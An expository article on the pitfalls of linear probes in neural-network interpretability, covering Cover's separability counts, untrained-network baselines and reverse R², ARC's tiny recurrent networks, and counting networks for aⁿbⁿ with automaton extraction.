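Two yes/no inputs give four hidden states, unless some of them merge. Four states can be divided into two pairs in three ways: by x1, by x2 and by XOR. If the states are the corners of a convex quadrilateral (one with no inward dent), a straight line can separate the pairs in every division except the one that pairs opposite corners. In the four-point network of the first section, that division is XOR.

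In general position, the only other possibility is that one state lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. The following layer gives such an arrangement:

h1 = ReLU(3x1 − 2x2), h2 = ReLU(3x2 − 2x1)

The hidden state is (0, 0) with both inputs off, (3, 0) with only x1 on, (0, 3) with only x2 on and (1, 1) with both on. The line 2h1 − h2 = 0.5 separates x1, 2h2 − h1 = 0.5 separates x2, and h1 + h2 = 2.5 separates XOR. AND and its negation are the only labellings that no line can separate, because the other three states surround (1, 1).

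If one of four points lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, a line can separate the points into two pairs in all three possible ways, wherever the points came from. Finding lines for x1, x2 and XOR in this plot therefore doesn't show that the layer learned to keep all three variables available. With any four clusters, a variable that divides them evenly has at least a two-in-three chance of being separable, even if it has nothing to do with the network.

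### How strong the evidence is

Suppose a researcher will always find a separating line if the network encodes a variable, and will find one at Cover's rate if the labels are unrelated to the hidden states. Finding a line then multiplies the odds that the network encodes the variable by the inverse of the share in the table. This factor is about 1.1 for four clusters, 4.4 for eight and 271 for sixteen. Sixteen clusters therefore give fairly strong evidence, but only if the researcher chose the variable in advance. A researcher who tries 100 unrelated variables on sixteen clusters has about a 31% chance of finding a line for at least one of them.

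Here N should be the number of clusters, not the number of inputs. If a thousand inputs fall into four tight clusters and a variable is constant within each cluster, the relevant figure is still 14 out of 16. Cover explicitly excluded this kind of clustering by category. *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2020) reports that the theorem has proved hard to extend to data with such structure.

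A line that separates the existing clusters may also be little help in predicting the next one. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if two lines that both separate the old points put it on opposite sides. This happens for 2N of the N² − N + 2 separable labellings of N points, by the rotation argument above. That is 57% of the separable labellings for four points, 28% for eight and 13% for sixteen.

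Wider layers can separate many more randomly labelled points. In d dimensions, every labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position is separable, and half the labellings of 2(d + 1) points are. Cover describes this as a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight. A line in the plane has three weights, counting the constant, so its capacity is six points. A hyperplane in a layer of 768 neurons has 769 weights and a capacity of 1,538 points. If we label 1,000 inputs by tossing coins, some hyperplane will almost certainly separate the two classes.

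Testing the probe on new inputs solves this problem for labels set by coin toss, because the probe will predict new tosses correctly only about half the time. But the labels researchers care about are not random. *Curse of dimensionality*, a post on the pattern-recognition blog 37steps, objects that Cover's reasoning treats all labellings as equally probable, which they never are in practice. For probes, this means that Cover's count understates how often a line will separate the labels for reasons unrelated to training.

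### Variables that survive random weights

If sixteen inputs are scattered across a plane, a random yes/no labelling of them has a 0.37% chance of being linearly separable. But a variable that is "yes" for the inputs in the right half is already separable. It stays separable when an untrained layer multiplies the inputs by a random 2 × 2 matrix, because such a matrix almost surely has an inverse. The separating line shows only that the layer preserved a separation already present in the inputs, even though comparison with random labels makes it look like strong evidence that the layer encodes the variable.

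ReLU makes a separable feature less likely to stay separable, and we can calculate by how much for two yes/no inputs. The hidden neurons have no bias, and we draw each weight independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. The table shows how often a line or hyperplane then separates the two values of each feature, x1 and XOR, in the hidden layer.

| Hidden neurons | x1 separable | XOR separable |
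|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 11% |
| 3 | 75% | 43% |
| 4 | 87% | 69% |
| 8 | 99% | 98% |

The figures come from the signs of each neuron's two weights. With two neurons, XOR is separable only if each neuron has one positive and one negative weight and the neurons respond to different inputs, as in network B. One draw in eight meets this condition. The negative weights must also be strong enough to put the state for both inputs below the line joining the two "yes" states, which happens in about 85% of those draws. XOR can become separable in more ways in wider layers, because a third neuron can move the four states out of a single plane, as the added neuron did in network B.

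These percentages are an untrained baseline, obtained by applying the same test to a network of the same shape with random weights. They are more useful for comparison than Cover's 14 out of 16 because they depend on the variable and the network. The variable x1 is already separable in the inputs, and it remains separable after a random two-neuron layer more often than not. XOR rarely becomes separable in such a layer, so finding it separable there would be some evidence of training, though in a layer of eight neurons it would be almost none.

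Hewitt and Liang introduced a different check in 2019, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in a vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, then trained a probe to predict the labels from a trained language model's hidden states. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe can pass this check and fail a comparison with an untrained baseline, or the reverse, because the two measure different things. The control task measures how much the probe can memorise, whereas the baseline uses the real labels with an untrained network to measure how much of the score comes from the inputs and the network's architecture.

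Researchers also compare real labels with shuffled ones. Lee and colleagues report that Guo and colleagues (2025) did this and found that embeddings fit attributes such as gender, age and occupation better than they fit randomly reassigned attributes. Lee and colleagues note that choosing a null hypothesis requires strong assumptions about how embeddings would look without linear representations. Shuffling breaks every connection between the inputs and the labels, including connections that a random network would preserve. An untrained network seems a more realistic example of "no linear representation", though even this is debatable because some variables are clearly separable in an untrained network.

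### Two known variables, across widths

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) compared random and trained networks in a simulation with two known variables. Each example began as a point (z1, z2) drawn at random from a square. A fixed formula turned the point into 256 numbers, each the cosine of a random weighted sum of z1 and z2 plus a random offset. The network received only these numbers. It had a ReLU layer followed by a linear layer of the same width, and probes read the linear layer's output.

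Kutluozen and colleagues left some networks at their random starting weights and trained the others to output z1 and z2 through a linear readout, with or without weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. The networks' widths ranged from 4 to 1,024. Since z1 and z2 are continuous, each probe was a linear regression, scored by R², the share of the variance in z1 and z2 that it predicted. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

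The trained networks scored about 1 on the probe at every width. The random networks' score rose smoothly with width and reached about 1 at a width of roughly 100, so from there on the probe score did not distinguish trained networks from random ones.

Kutluozen and colleagues explain this with a classical result about random features. Suppose a variable equals an average, taken over all possible random neurons, of each neuron's activation times some coefficient. A layer of d random neurons supplies a sample of d terms from that average. A linear probe can therefore estimate the variable by a sample mean, and the bound on its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. To predict k variables with a squared error of at most ε, except with probability δ, it is enough to have

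d = kK²B² / (εδ)

neurons, where K is a limit on the size of the activations and B is a limit on the typical size of the coefficients. Roughly speaking, smoother variables need smaller coefficients and so fewer neurons. The theorem does not mention training, and for a large enough d it covers any variable that can be written as such an average.

To distinguish the networks, Kutluozen and colleagues proposed three further measurements. One of them, reverse R², turns the regression around and predicts the hidden state f from the variables z:

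reverse R² = 1 − (variance of f left over after the best linear prediction from z) / (total variance of f)

Suppose a layer has ten neurons with equal variance. Two of them hold z1 and z2, and the other eight hold quantities uncorrelated with either. A probe recovers z1 and z2 perfectly, so the ordinary (forward) R² is 1. But z1 and z2 account for only 20% of the layer's variance, so reverse R² is 0.2.

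Spectral concentration measures whether the variables lie along the layer's main directions of variation. These are its principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the hidden states vary along them. For two independent variables, the measure is calculated by rescaling the first two components to equal variance and averaging the share of each component's variance that the variables predict linearly. The out-of-distribution test fits a probe on one range of inputs and tests it on another. In the simulation, the probe was fitted to points less than 0.8 from the centre of the square and tested on points farther out.

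| Network, width 1,024 | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Out-of-distribution R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reverse R² distinguishes the three kinds of network most clearly. In the network trained with weight decay, two principal components accounted for 99.6% of the variance, and a plot of the hidden states along them showed the original square lying flat. In the random network, the same square was bent into a saddle along directions the probe did not use. The other measurements became less useful as the layers widened. The spectral concentration of random networks rose from 0.16 at width 4 to 0.71 at width 1,024, and their out-of-distribution scores approached those of the trained networks.

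The gap between 0.78 and 0.99 shows that training on a variable is not enough to make it dominate the layer. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay explains the gap, because it penalises the large readout weights needed to read a variable from a direction with little variance. This agrees with Braun and colleagues' finding that small activations and weights favour hidden layers that mirror the task.

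Reverse R² does not show whether the network uses a variable. In the four-point network of the first section, x1 and x2 together have a reverse R² of about 0.97. The variable x2 alone accounts for 42% of the variance, although the network's answer never depends on it.

A low score is also hard to interpret. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a variable faithfully encoded along a curve scores low, because their measurements are linear. Suppose two neurons encode an angle θ, from −180° to 180°, as h1 = 1 + cos θ and h2 = 1 + sin θ. The hidden states form a circle and depend only on θ. Yet reverse R² is only about 0.30, because a linear function of θ fits a circle poorly. If we describe the angle by the pair (cos θ, sin θ) instead, the score becomes 1, although the network has not changed. The measurements also give little weight to variables encoded in low-variance directions or in superposition.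 A low score rules out the claim that the chosen variables dominate the layer linearly, but the layer may still encode them in some other way.

### Pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues then applied the measurements to pretrained vision models. For most tests they used SVG-World, a set of 20,000 computer-drawn scenes they made for the purpose. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and the 12 variables are the horizontal position and depth of each figure. Half the scenes have an underwater style and half a Western style, with the same underlying layout.

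A badly tuned probe can make an untrained baseline look much weaker than it is. DINOv3 is a family of image models trained without labels. In the middle-sized version, with 768 features, probes recovered the positions with a forward R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same model with random weights. These probes used ridge regression, which penalises large probe weights, with the same penalty for both models. The random features had much less variance, so they needed larger probe weights, and the penalty lowered their score more. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty separately for each model, the pretrained score was 0.91 and the random score doubled to 0.66.

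Even a comparison with the corrected baseline may overstate the benefit of pretraining. A linear probe on the raw images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, recovered the positions with an R² of 0.995, higher than for any of the models. ResNet-50, an older image model of a different design, scored 0.93 with pretrained weights and 0.95 with random ones. High forward scores on these scenes are therefore weak evidence of what pretraining adds.

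How well a probe can predict a variable from an untrained network's features depends on the variable. In an earlier test with drawings of a single face, features from DINOv3 with random weights predicted the face's position, size and skin colour about as well as pretrained features did. They failed on the geometry of the eyes and mouth, where R² was at most 0.23 with random weights and between 0.67 and 0.99 with pretrained ones. On SVG-World, too, the random model did much worse on the small animals than on the people. A probe score for a small detail can therefore be good evidence of learning even when a similar score for a large object is not.

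Reverse R² gave a clearer difference on SVG-World. All six pretrained vision transformers (a common type of image model that includes DINOv3) scored between 0.17 and 0.28 when probed on their summary vector or patch average, while their random versions scored less than 0.03. Twelve variables cannot account for all the variance of a layer that varies in hundreds of directions, so Kutluozen and colleagues also calculated a ceiling. With r independent variables, reverse R² cannot exceed the share of variance in the first r principal components. The pretrained transformers reached about a quarter to a half of this ceiling, and the random ones about a twentieth. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, pretrained models reached 28–36% of the ceiling and random ones 7–11%.

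In the out-of-distribution test on SVG-World, a probe was fitted in one drawing style and applied in the other. For DINOv3, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 when the style changed. For DINOv3 with random weights, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23, so the advantage of pretraining stayed about the same. This is probably the best evidence in the study that pretraining produced directions for position that don't depend on style, but it doesn't extend to every model. The image model CLIP transferred almost as well with random weights as with pretrained weights, and ResNet-50 transferred better with random weights.

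On simpler images, reverse R² could be higher for an untrained network than for a trained one. On the dSprites benchmark, which consists of single shapes on a plain background, pretrained DINOv3 had a higher forward R² than random weights (0.42 against 0.16) but a lower reverse R² (0.09 against 0.61). Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this to the images. When position and size account for much of the variation in the pixels, they will also account for much of the variance in a random network that stays close to its input. A high reverse R² therefore does not prove learning either. For two of the six combinations of transformer and benchmark, changing how the variables were written as numbers reversed which network scored higher.

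### Why width changes the meaning of a score

The scores below show how the untrained baseline changes across the three sizes of DINOv3. They are for positions in SVG-World, with the penalty tuned separately for each network.

| Model | Width | Forward R², pretrained | Forward R², random | Reverse R², pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 384 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| DINOv3-B | 768 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
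| DINOv3-L | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

The pretrained scores barely change, but the random scores rise, so the difference between them falls from 0.41 to 0.17. The positions also account for a shrinking share of the pretrained layer. Width may not be the only cause, since the largest model also has more layers, but the pattern matches the simulation and the calculation for XOR.

A high probe score is weaker evidence that a feature is encoded when the layer is wide. A random layer of two neurons makes XOR separable about one time in nine, and a line would be unlikely to separate sixteen of its clusters correctly if the labels were random. In the simulation, probes recovered both variables almost perfectly from a random layer of a hundred neurons. Kutluozen and colleagues did not test layers narrower than four neurons, so the evidence for exactly two neurons comes from the geometry, not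 from their experiments.

Ostojic and Fusi describe the same trade-off in neuroscience. Random patterns of activity tend to be high-dimensional, so a linear readout can divide them in many ways, but what it learns from some conditions generalises poorly to others. A probe may recover a variable from a wide layer only because it could recover almost any variable from that layer. This is one proposed explanation for why probes find XORs in the language model LLaMA. A score from a wide layer is informative to the extent that it exceeds the score from a random network of the same width, with a probe tuned for each.

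## Two recurrent networks that compare and count

The networks described so far receive all their inputs at once, but a recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. At each step it multiplies the previous hidden state by a matrix of recurrent weights, adds the new item multiplied by the input weights, and applies the activation function to get the next hidden state. It uses the same weights at every step, and a readout turns the last hidden state into the output. An earlier item can affect the output only through the hidden state, so the recurrent weights determine which parts of one hidden state can reach the next.

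### Finding the smaller of two numbers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of very small networks trained on simple tasks. The networks in one family read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest. The smallest of them reads only two numbers, so it has to find the position of the smaller one. It has two hidden ReLU neurons, no biases and ten parameters (two input weights, four recurrent weights and four output weights). On pairs of numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, it makes about 1 error in 13,000.

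By studying the trained weights, ARC was able to write down a hand-built version that is always right. Its input weights are +1 and −1, its recurrent weights are [−1, 1; 1, −1] and its output weights are [1, −1; −1, 1]. Let x0 be the first number and x1 the second. The hidden state starts at (0, 0), so after the first number it is

(h1, h2) = (ReLU(x0), ReLU(−x0)).

The first neuron holds x0 if x0 is positive, and the second holds its size if x0 is negative. Either way, h1 − h2 = x0. The recurrent weights turn this state into (−x0, x0), the second number adds (x1, −x1), and after ReLU the state is

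(ReLU(x1 − x0), ReLU(x0 − x1)).

The output weights then give the first position a score of x1 − x0 and the second position a score of x0 − x1, so the position with the smaller number gets the higher score.

Suppose the two numbers are 0.5 and 0.4. The first hidden state is (0.5, 0), which the recurrent weights turn into (−0.5, 0.5). Adding (0.4, −0.4) gives (−0.1, 0.1), and ReLU makes this (0, 0.1). The scores are −0.1 and 0.1, so the network correctly picks the second position.

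### Three variables in the first hidden state

The first hidden states form an L when plotted in the plane, with those for positive x0 along the horizontal axis and those for negative x0 along the vertical axis.

| x0 | First hidden state | h1 − h2 | h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (0, 2) | −2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |

A linear probe can recover x0 exactly, as h1 − h2, and the network uses this value. If we replace the state (0.5, 0) with (0, 0.5), the state for x0 = −0.5, and then feed in 0.4 as before, the scores become 0.9 and −0.9. The network now picks the first position, which is the correct answer for the inputs −0.5 and 0.4.

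The variable "x0 is positive" is also linearly separable, by the line h1 = h2. But the line h1 − h2 = 0.3 separates "x0 exceeds 0.3" just as well, and the next step treats zero like any other value, so the L's corner at zero does not show that the network sorts first numbers into positive and negative. With x1 = 1, the network gives the same answer for x0 = 0.5 and x0 = −0.5, but a different answer for x0 = 2. The sign predicts the answer fairly well, since the second number is smaller in 75% of the pairs where x0 is positive. That correlation comes from the value of x0, and the network does not use the sign separately.

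The third variable is "|x0| exceeds 1", which is true of numbers above 1 and below −1. No single threshold on the number line separates these from the numbers in between. The line h1 + h2 = 1 in the hidden layer does separate them, because the two activations sum to |x0|. The hidden layer has made the variable linearly separable when it was not in the input, and DiCarlo and Cox took this to be the job of the visual system.

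But the next step does not depend on this sum at all, because, as in Beshkov's overlap solution, it receives only differences between activations, here h2 − h1 and h1 − h2. For example, adding 0.5 to each activation of (0.5, 0) gives (1, 0.5). The sum rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so a probe for "|x0| exceeds 1" changes from "no" to "yes", but the next hidden state is still (0, 0.1) and the scores do not change.

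No input produces the state (1, 0.5), since one of the two neurons is always silent, and edits to impossible states can mislead. The conclusion here doesn't depend on the edit, because the sum cancels out for any pair of activations. The network uses x0 but not |x0|, even though x0 determines |x0|. The values 2 and −2 have the same |x0| but push the scores in opposite directions, so |x0| alone gives the next step no usable information. It doesn't help to predict the answer either. Reversing the signs of both numbers reverses the answer but leaves |x0| unchanged, so among pairs with |x0| above 1, each position is correct half the time.

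The sum is a by-product of the way the network stores x0. A single ReLU neuron would lose either the negative or the positive values, so the network needs two neurons with input weights of opposite sign. Any such pair makes "|x0| exceeds 1" separable. Two random input weights have opposite signs half the time, so an untrained network of this shape would pass the same test half the time.

### From the hand-built weights to the trained ones

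ARC gives ranges for the trained weights. The neurons can be rescaled so that the input weights are +1 and −1 without changing the output. The recurrent weights then have the form [−a, b; c, −d], where a and d are above 0 and at most 1, and b and c are at least 1. Adding s to both activations raises the next step's sums by (b − a)s and (c − d)s. These are both zero only if all four weights have size 1, as in the hand-built network. The ranges alone therefore don't show that the trained network's next step doesn't depend on h1 + h2.

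The network's accuracy gives a tighter constraint. ARC subtracted the first position's score from the second's and found that the plane of possible inputs divides into six regions. In each region the difference in scores is px0 − qx1, for some positive p and q. In four of the regions, p and q differ in a direction that keeps the answer right. The other two contain the line x0 = x1, so p and q must be almost equal there, and they agree to about 1 part in 2,048. The network's boundary is therefore slightly tilted from the true one, and about 1 in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or 1 in 13,000, falls between the two.

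The same near-equality limits the effect of h1 + h2. Both neurons are active after the second number in those two regions. In the region where x0 is positive, the first hidden state is (x0, 0), so p is the weight of h1 in the difference in scores. In the region where x0 is negative, the first hidden state is (0, −x0), so p is minus the weight of h2. Since q is the same in both regions and p is nearly equal to q in each, h1 and h2 have almost exactly opposite weights. The difference in scores therefore depends on h1 − h2 and hardly at all on h1 + h2.

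The weights [−0.5, 1.5; 1.5, −0.5], which are invented but within the published ranges, show how this works. The output weights are the same as in the hand-built network, and x1 is 0.4.

| Recurrent weights | First hidden state | Second hidden state | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1; 1, −1] | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.1) | −0.1, 0.1 |
| [−1, 1; 1, −1] | (1, 0.5), edited | (0, 0.1) | −0.1, 0.1 |
| [−0.5, 1.5; 1.5, −0.5] | (0.5, 0) | (0.15, 0.35) | −0.2, 0.2 |
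| [−0.5, 1.5; 1.5, −0.5] | (1, 0.5), edited | (0.65, 0.85) | −0.2, 0.2 |

With the invented weights, the edit raises both activations in the second hidden state by 0.5, and the readout cancels the change. The cancellation fails when only one neuron is active. If x1 is 2, for example, the edit moves the scores from 1.75 and −1.75 to 2.25 and −2.25, which widens the margin but leaves the answer the same. Raising both activations equally can never turn off an active neuron, because b − a and c − d are never negative, so in the trained network too, such an edit should change the answer only for near-ties. The hand-built network therefore makes no use of "|x0| exceeds 1", and the trained network's answers hardly depend on it.

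### Larger versions of the same task

ARC's demanding standard for understanding a network requires an explanation that yields an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. One way to judge the estimate is to compare it with random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. Another, "surprise accounting", adds up, in bits, the coincidences that the explanation leaves unexplained. For the ten-parameter network the total is about 40 bits, of which 22 come from the near-equality of p and q in the two critical regions. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection that training did, and so counts the network as fully understood.

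The next network has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking its regions one by one is no longer good enough by this standard, so the researchers used approximate symmetries among the weights to shorten the check. Their accuracy estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and they believe they more or less understand the network. They also hand-built an improved version that is right 99.99% of the time.

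At 432 parameters the explanation is incomplete. This network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers did find features in it. Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly isolated circuit, whose rules, with rounded weights, are

new n2 = ReLU(n2 + n4), new n4 = ReLU(x − n2 − n4),

where x is the latest number. If the network reads 1, 3 and 2, the pair (n2, n4) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0). The sum n2 + n4 is 1, then 3, then 3, which is the largest number so far (or zero, if every number so far is negative). Neuron 7 takes in this sum and computes how far the latest number falls below the maximum. Neurons 2, 6 and 1 hold information about the maximum with the latest, second-latest or third-latest number left out. Such values are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the lowered maximum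 is then the second largest.

A probe would also find the running maximum, since it is a sum of two activations. The weights are better evidence than a probe because they show how the network forms the sum and which neurons receive it. But the analysis covers only five of the 16 neurons, and most of the rest have denser connections. ARC built a network by hand on the same principle, with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one. The approximations are also worse for more complex neurons. ARC could not use these features to estimate the network's accuracy adequately.

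Martin Keane, who posted notes on this network on the forum LessWrong, instead recorded which ReLUs are active at each step so that he could combine the steps of a run into one linear map. He reports that the hidden state moves along a spiral and that the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into scores for the ten positions. If so, the network encodes a position as an angle, and looking for one direction along which the position number increases would be a poor way to find it. An account of this geometry would meet ARC's standard only if it also predicted the error rate.

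### Counting with a contracting map

The comparison network stores one number for one step. A counting network has to distinguish a growing number of possible counts, and its hidden states get closer together as the count rises.

The usual test is the language aⁿbⁿ, the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on). A finite automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads each symbol. No finite automaton can recognise exactly this language, because it would need a different state for every possible number of a's. The textbook solution is to add a counter or a stack.

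A neuron whose activation can take any value between 0 and 1 can do the counting by itself. Let its activation h start at 0 and move halfway towards 1 with each a, so that the new h is (h + 1)/2. After n a's,

h = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

Each b changes h to 2h − 1, which undoes one halving. The activation goes back through the same values and reaches 0 at the last b, so a threshold of 0.25 detects the end of the string. The second neuron can record whether the b's have started.

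| Number of a's | h | Gap from the previous count | Margin for "at least this many" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.9961 | 0.0039 | 0.0020 |
| 16 | 0.999985 | 0.000015 | 0.0000076 |

For every k, a line separates "at least k a's so far" from "fewer than k", so each of these variables is linearly separable. The margin is 2^−(k+1), which halves each time k increases by one but never reaches zero. Some other variables, such as "exactly three a's", are not linearly separable, because the states with fewer than three a's and those with more lie on opposite sides of it along the same line.

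In practice, the shrinking margins limit how high the network can count. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 1 − 2⁻²⁵ rounds to 1, so every count from 25 upwards has the same hidden state. Noise causes mistakes at lower counts, because each b doubles any error in h. After n a's, an error must be smaller than 2^−(n+2) for the network to get the end of the string right, which is about 0.001 for eight a's. Maass and Orponen prove in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that even arbitrarily small noise reduces networks with continuous activations to the power of finite automata. The hidden states are therefore linearly separable for every k only if the equation is computed without noise.

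### How trained networks count

*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995) describes recurrent networks with two hidden neurons that learned to predict the next symbol in strings of up to eleven a's followed by the same number of b's. The next symbol is unpredictable during the a's. From the first b onwards, a network can predict every symbol correctly by predicting b until the last b and then the a that starts the next string. In the two networks studied most closely, a nearly vertical line divides the plane of hidden states, and the readout predicts a to the left of it and b to the right.

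The first network worked much like the contracting map. Its state moved steadily along one axis during the a's and along the other during the b's. It was correct up to n = 8, but after nine a's its state crossed the dividing line at the eighth b, one symbol too early. The second network was correct up to n = 16, well beyond its training strings. With each a, its state jumped across a fixed point (a state that another a would leave unchanged) and landed closer to it each time. With each b, its state jumped across a second fixed point and landed farther away each time, until the last jump crossed the dividing line.

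The analysis compares the rates at which these distances change. A rate of 0.5 halves the distance from the fixed point at each step, and a negative rate also moves the state to the other side of that point. For the b's to undo the a's, one rate should be the inverse of the other. The last two networks below had the same design but different training conditions, and Janet Wiles found the one that reached 25.

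| Longest n | Movement | Rate during a's | Rate during b's | Rate needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | steady | 0.408 | 0.832 | 2.45 |
| 16 | alternating | −0.710 | −1.455 | −1.41 |
| 7 | steady | 0.242 | 1.29 | 4.14 |
| 25 | alternating | −0.637 | −1.536 | −1.57 |

The rates nearly match only in the two networks that generalised. A good match is not enough, because the first b must also move the state to the right distance from the second fixed point. But the rates help explain where the counting stops. In the network that reached 16, each pair of an a and a b multiplies the distance by about 1.03 instead of leaving it unchanged. If that rate held throughout the run, the state would be 66% too far out after sixteen pairs. By then the a's alone would have shrunk the initial distance to about 0.4% of its size.

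The network that reached 16 also correctly predicted the end of strings such as aabaabbb, which contain equal numbers of a's and b's in a mixed order, although it had not been trained on any such strings. This is good evidence that the hidden state tracks the number of unmatched a's, because a network that had only learned to handle a block of a's followed by a block of b's would probably have failed.

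Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, expected to find a neuron whose activation rose with each a. Instead, both neurons oscillated in the best of their two-neuron networks, and Wiles and Elman compared the process to winding up a spring and letting it unwind. They concluded that one cannot read the current count from the hidden state at a given moment, although during the b's one can tell how many remain. This conclusion seems too strong for the a's. The network predicts a different number of b's after five a's than after six, so the two hidden states must differ, and a sufficiently precise probe could distinguish them. The conclusion is more plausible for the b's, since a network with two b's left can be in nearly the same state whether the string began with five a's or ten.

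Steady and alternating networks also make different variables linearly separable. Suppose the signed distance from the fixed point is multiplied by −1/2 each time the network reads an a. Starting from 1, it becomes −1/2, 1/4, −1/8 and so on. A line through the fixed point now separates odd counts from even ones, which no line could do in the steady network. But "at least two a's" is no longer separable, because its states lie between the states for zero and one a.

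The task's definition doesn't involve odd and even numbers, but this network uses the distinction. Suppose each b multiplies the signed distance from the fixed point by −2, so that it returns to 1 at the last b, and a threshold of 0.75 detects the end. If we reflect the state through the fixed point before the b's begin, the distance is −1 at the last b and 2 one step later, so the network detects the end one b too late. An experimenter who tested only the variables in the task's definition would miss the network's use of odd and even.

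Training does not find such solutions reliably. Wiles and Elman trained 20 networks from different starting weights. After a million inputs, nine had learned the language up to n = 7, while the others accepted any number of a's followed by any number of b's. After two million, four were correct up to n = 12 and one up to n = 18. After three million, none was correct beyond n = 11, and many of those that had generalised had gone back to predicting their latest input. Wiles and Elman extended the best network to n = 85 by adjusting its recurrent weights by hand. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* credits Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) with later showing that a recurrent network can process a language of this kind by counting up and down, and itself reports networks that also copy and store a count.

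### Kolen's objection to reading states from clusters

Researchers often try to find out what a recurrent network has learned by turning it into a finite automaton. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes the common method. Researchers collect hidden states from many strings, group them into clusters, and treat each cluster as a state of the automaton. They then record which cluster follows which when the network reads each symbol. Often the same symbol leads from one cluster to two different clusters, and the usual remedy is to keep the more frequent transition and drop the other.

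In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argues that this procedure can produce automata that the network does not implement. In automata theory, two states are the same if and only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs, but a cluster only groups hidden states that are close together now. His example is a network with three hidden neurons that outputs A or B depending on whether the first neuron's activation is negative. He started it from a thousand points within a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps the points were on both sides of the line between A and B, and after fifty they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. Any clustering method would have grouped the thousand points together at the start, even though their later outputs differ, and using smaller clusters would only delay the split.

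The counting map has the same problem in a milder form. If we divide the values of h into cells 0.01 wide, the last cell contains every count from seven upwards. The extracted automaton would have a single state for "seven or more", and after seven b's that state would not determine whether the string was over. With cells 0.001 wide, the problem starts at ten. Dropping the less frequent transition would make the automaton deterministic but wrong about all the longer strings.

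Kolen also objects to the dividing lines themselves, arguing that the "researcher's bias" determines which kind of machine a system appears to be. He imagines a dot moving round a circle at constant speed, observed at regular intervals. If the observer writes r when the dot is to the right of a line and l when it is to the left, the record consists of runs of r's followed by runs of l's of nearly equal length. Taken over many speeds, these runs form a language that, like aⁿbⁿ, requires a counter or a stack. If the observer instead divides the circle into three regions, the same motion produces runs that form a language from a still more complex class.

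He exempts networks without recurrence, arguing that each of their layers keeps neighbouring points together. That is not always true, because a layer with large weights can pull neighbours apart and a ReLU layer can merge distant points. But a network with three layers can stretch a small difference only three times, whereas a recurrent network stretches it again at every step.

### Testing for an automaton at finer resolution

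The main reply is that some recurrent networks do behave as finite automata, and that extraction works for those. Casey (1996) supplied the theory in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, summarise the result as showing that extraction will succeed at a fine enough resolution if the network robustly models a finite automaton. This leaves open how to tell whether a given network meets that condition.

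Blair and Pollack proposed a test for whether a network is an automaton and tried it on networks with two hidden neurons. They start from the network's readout line, which divides the hidden states into "accept" and "reject" regions. They then split each region according to where the next symbol sends its points, and repeat. Two points stay together only as long as they lead to the same outputs, which is the definition of a state that Kolen insisted on. The splitting stops if every symbol sends each region entirely into one region, and Blair and Pollack prove that the resulting automaton then matches the network exactly. If the network is not an automaton, the splitting never ends.

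A computer can't split a continuous plane indefinitely, so they rounded the hidden states to a grid of 200 by 200 points and then to one of 500 by 500. An automaton whose size stays the same on the finer grid is probably real. They used the seven languages that Tomita introduced in 1982, and the table shows four of them.

| Network | States on the 200 × 200 grid | States on the 500 × 500 grid | States in the smallest automaton for the task |
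|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| N2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| N4, early in training | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| N4, later | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| N5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |

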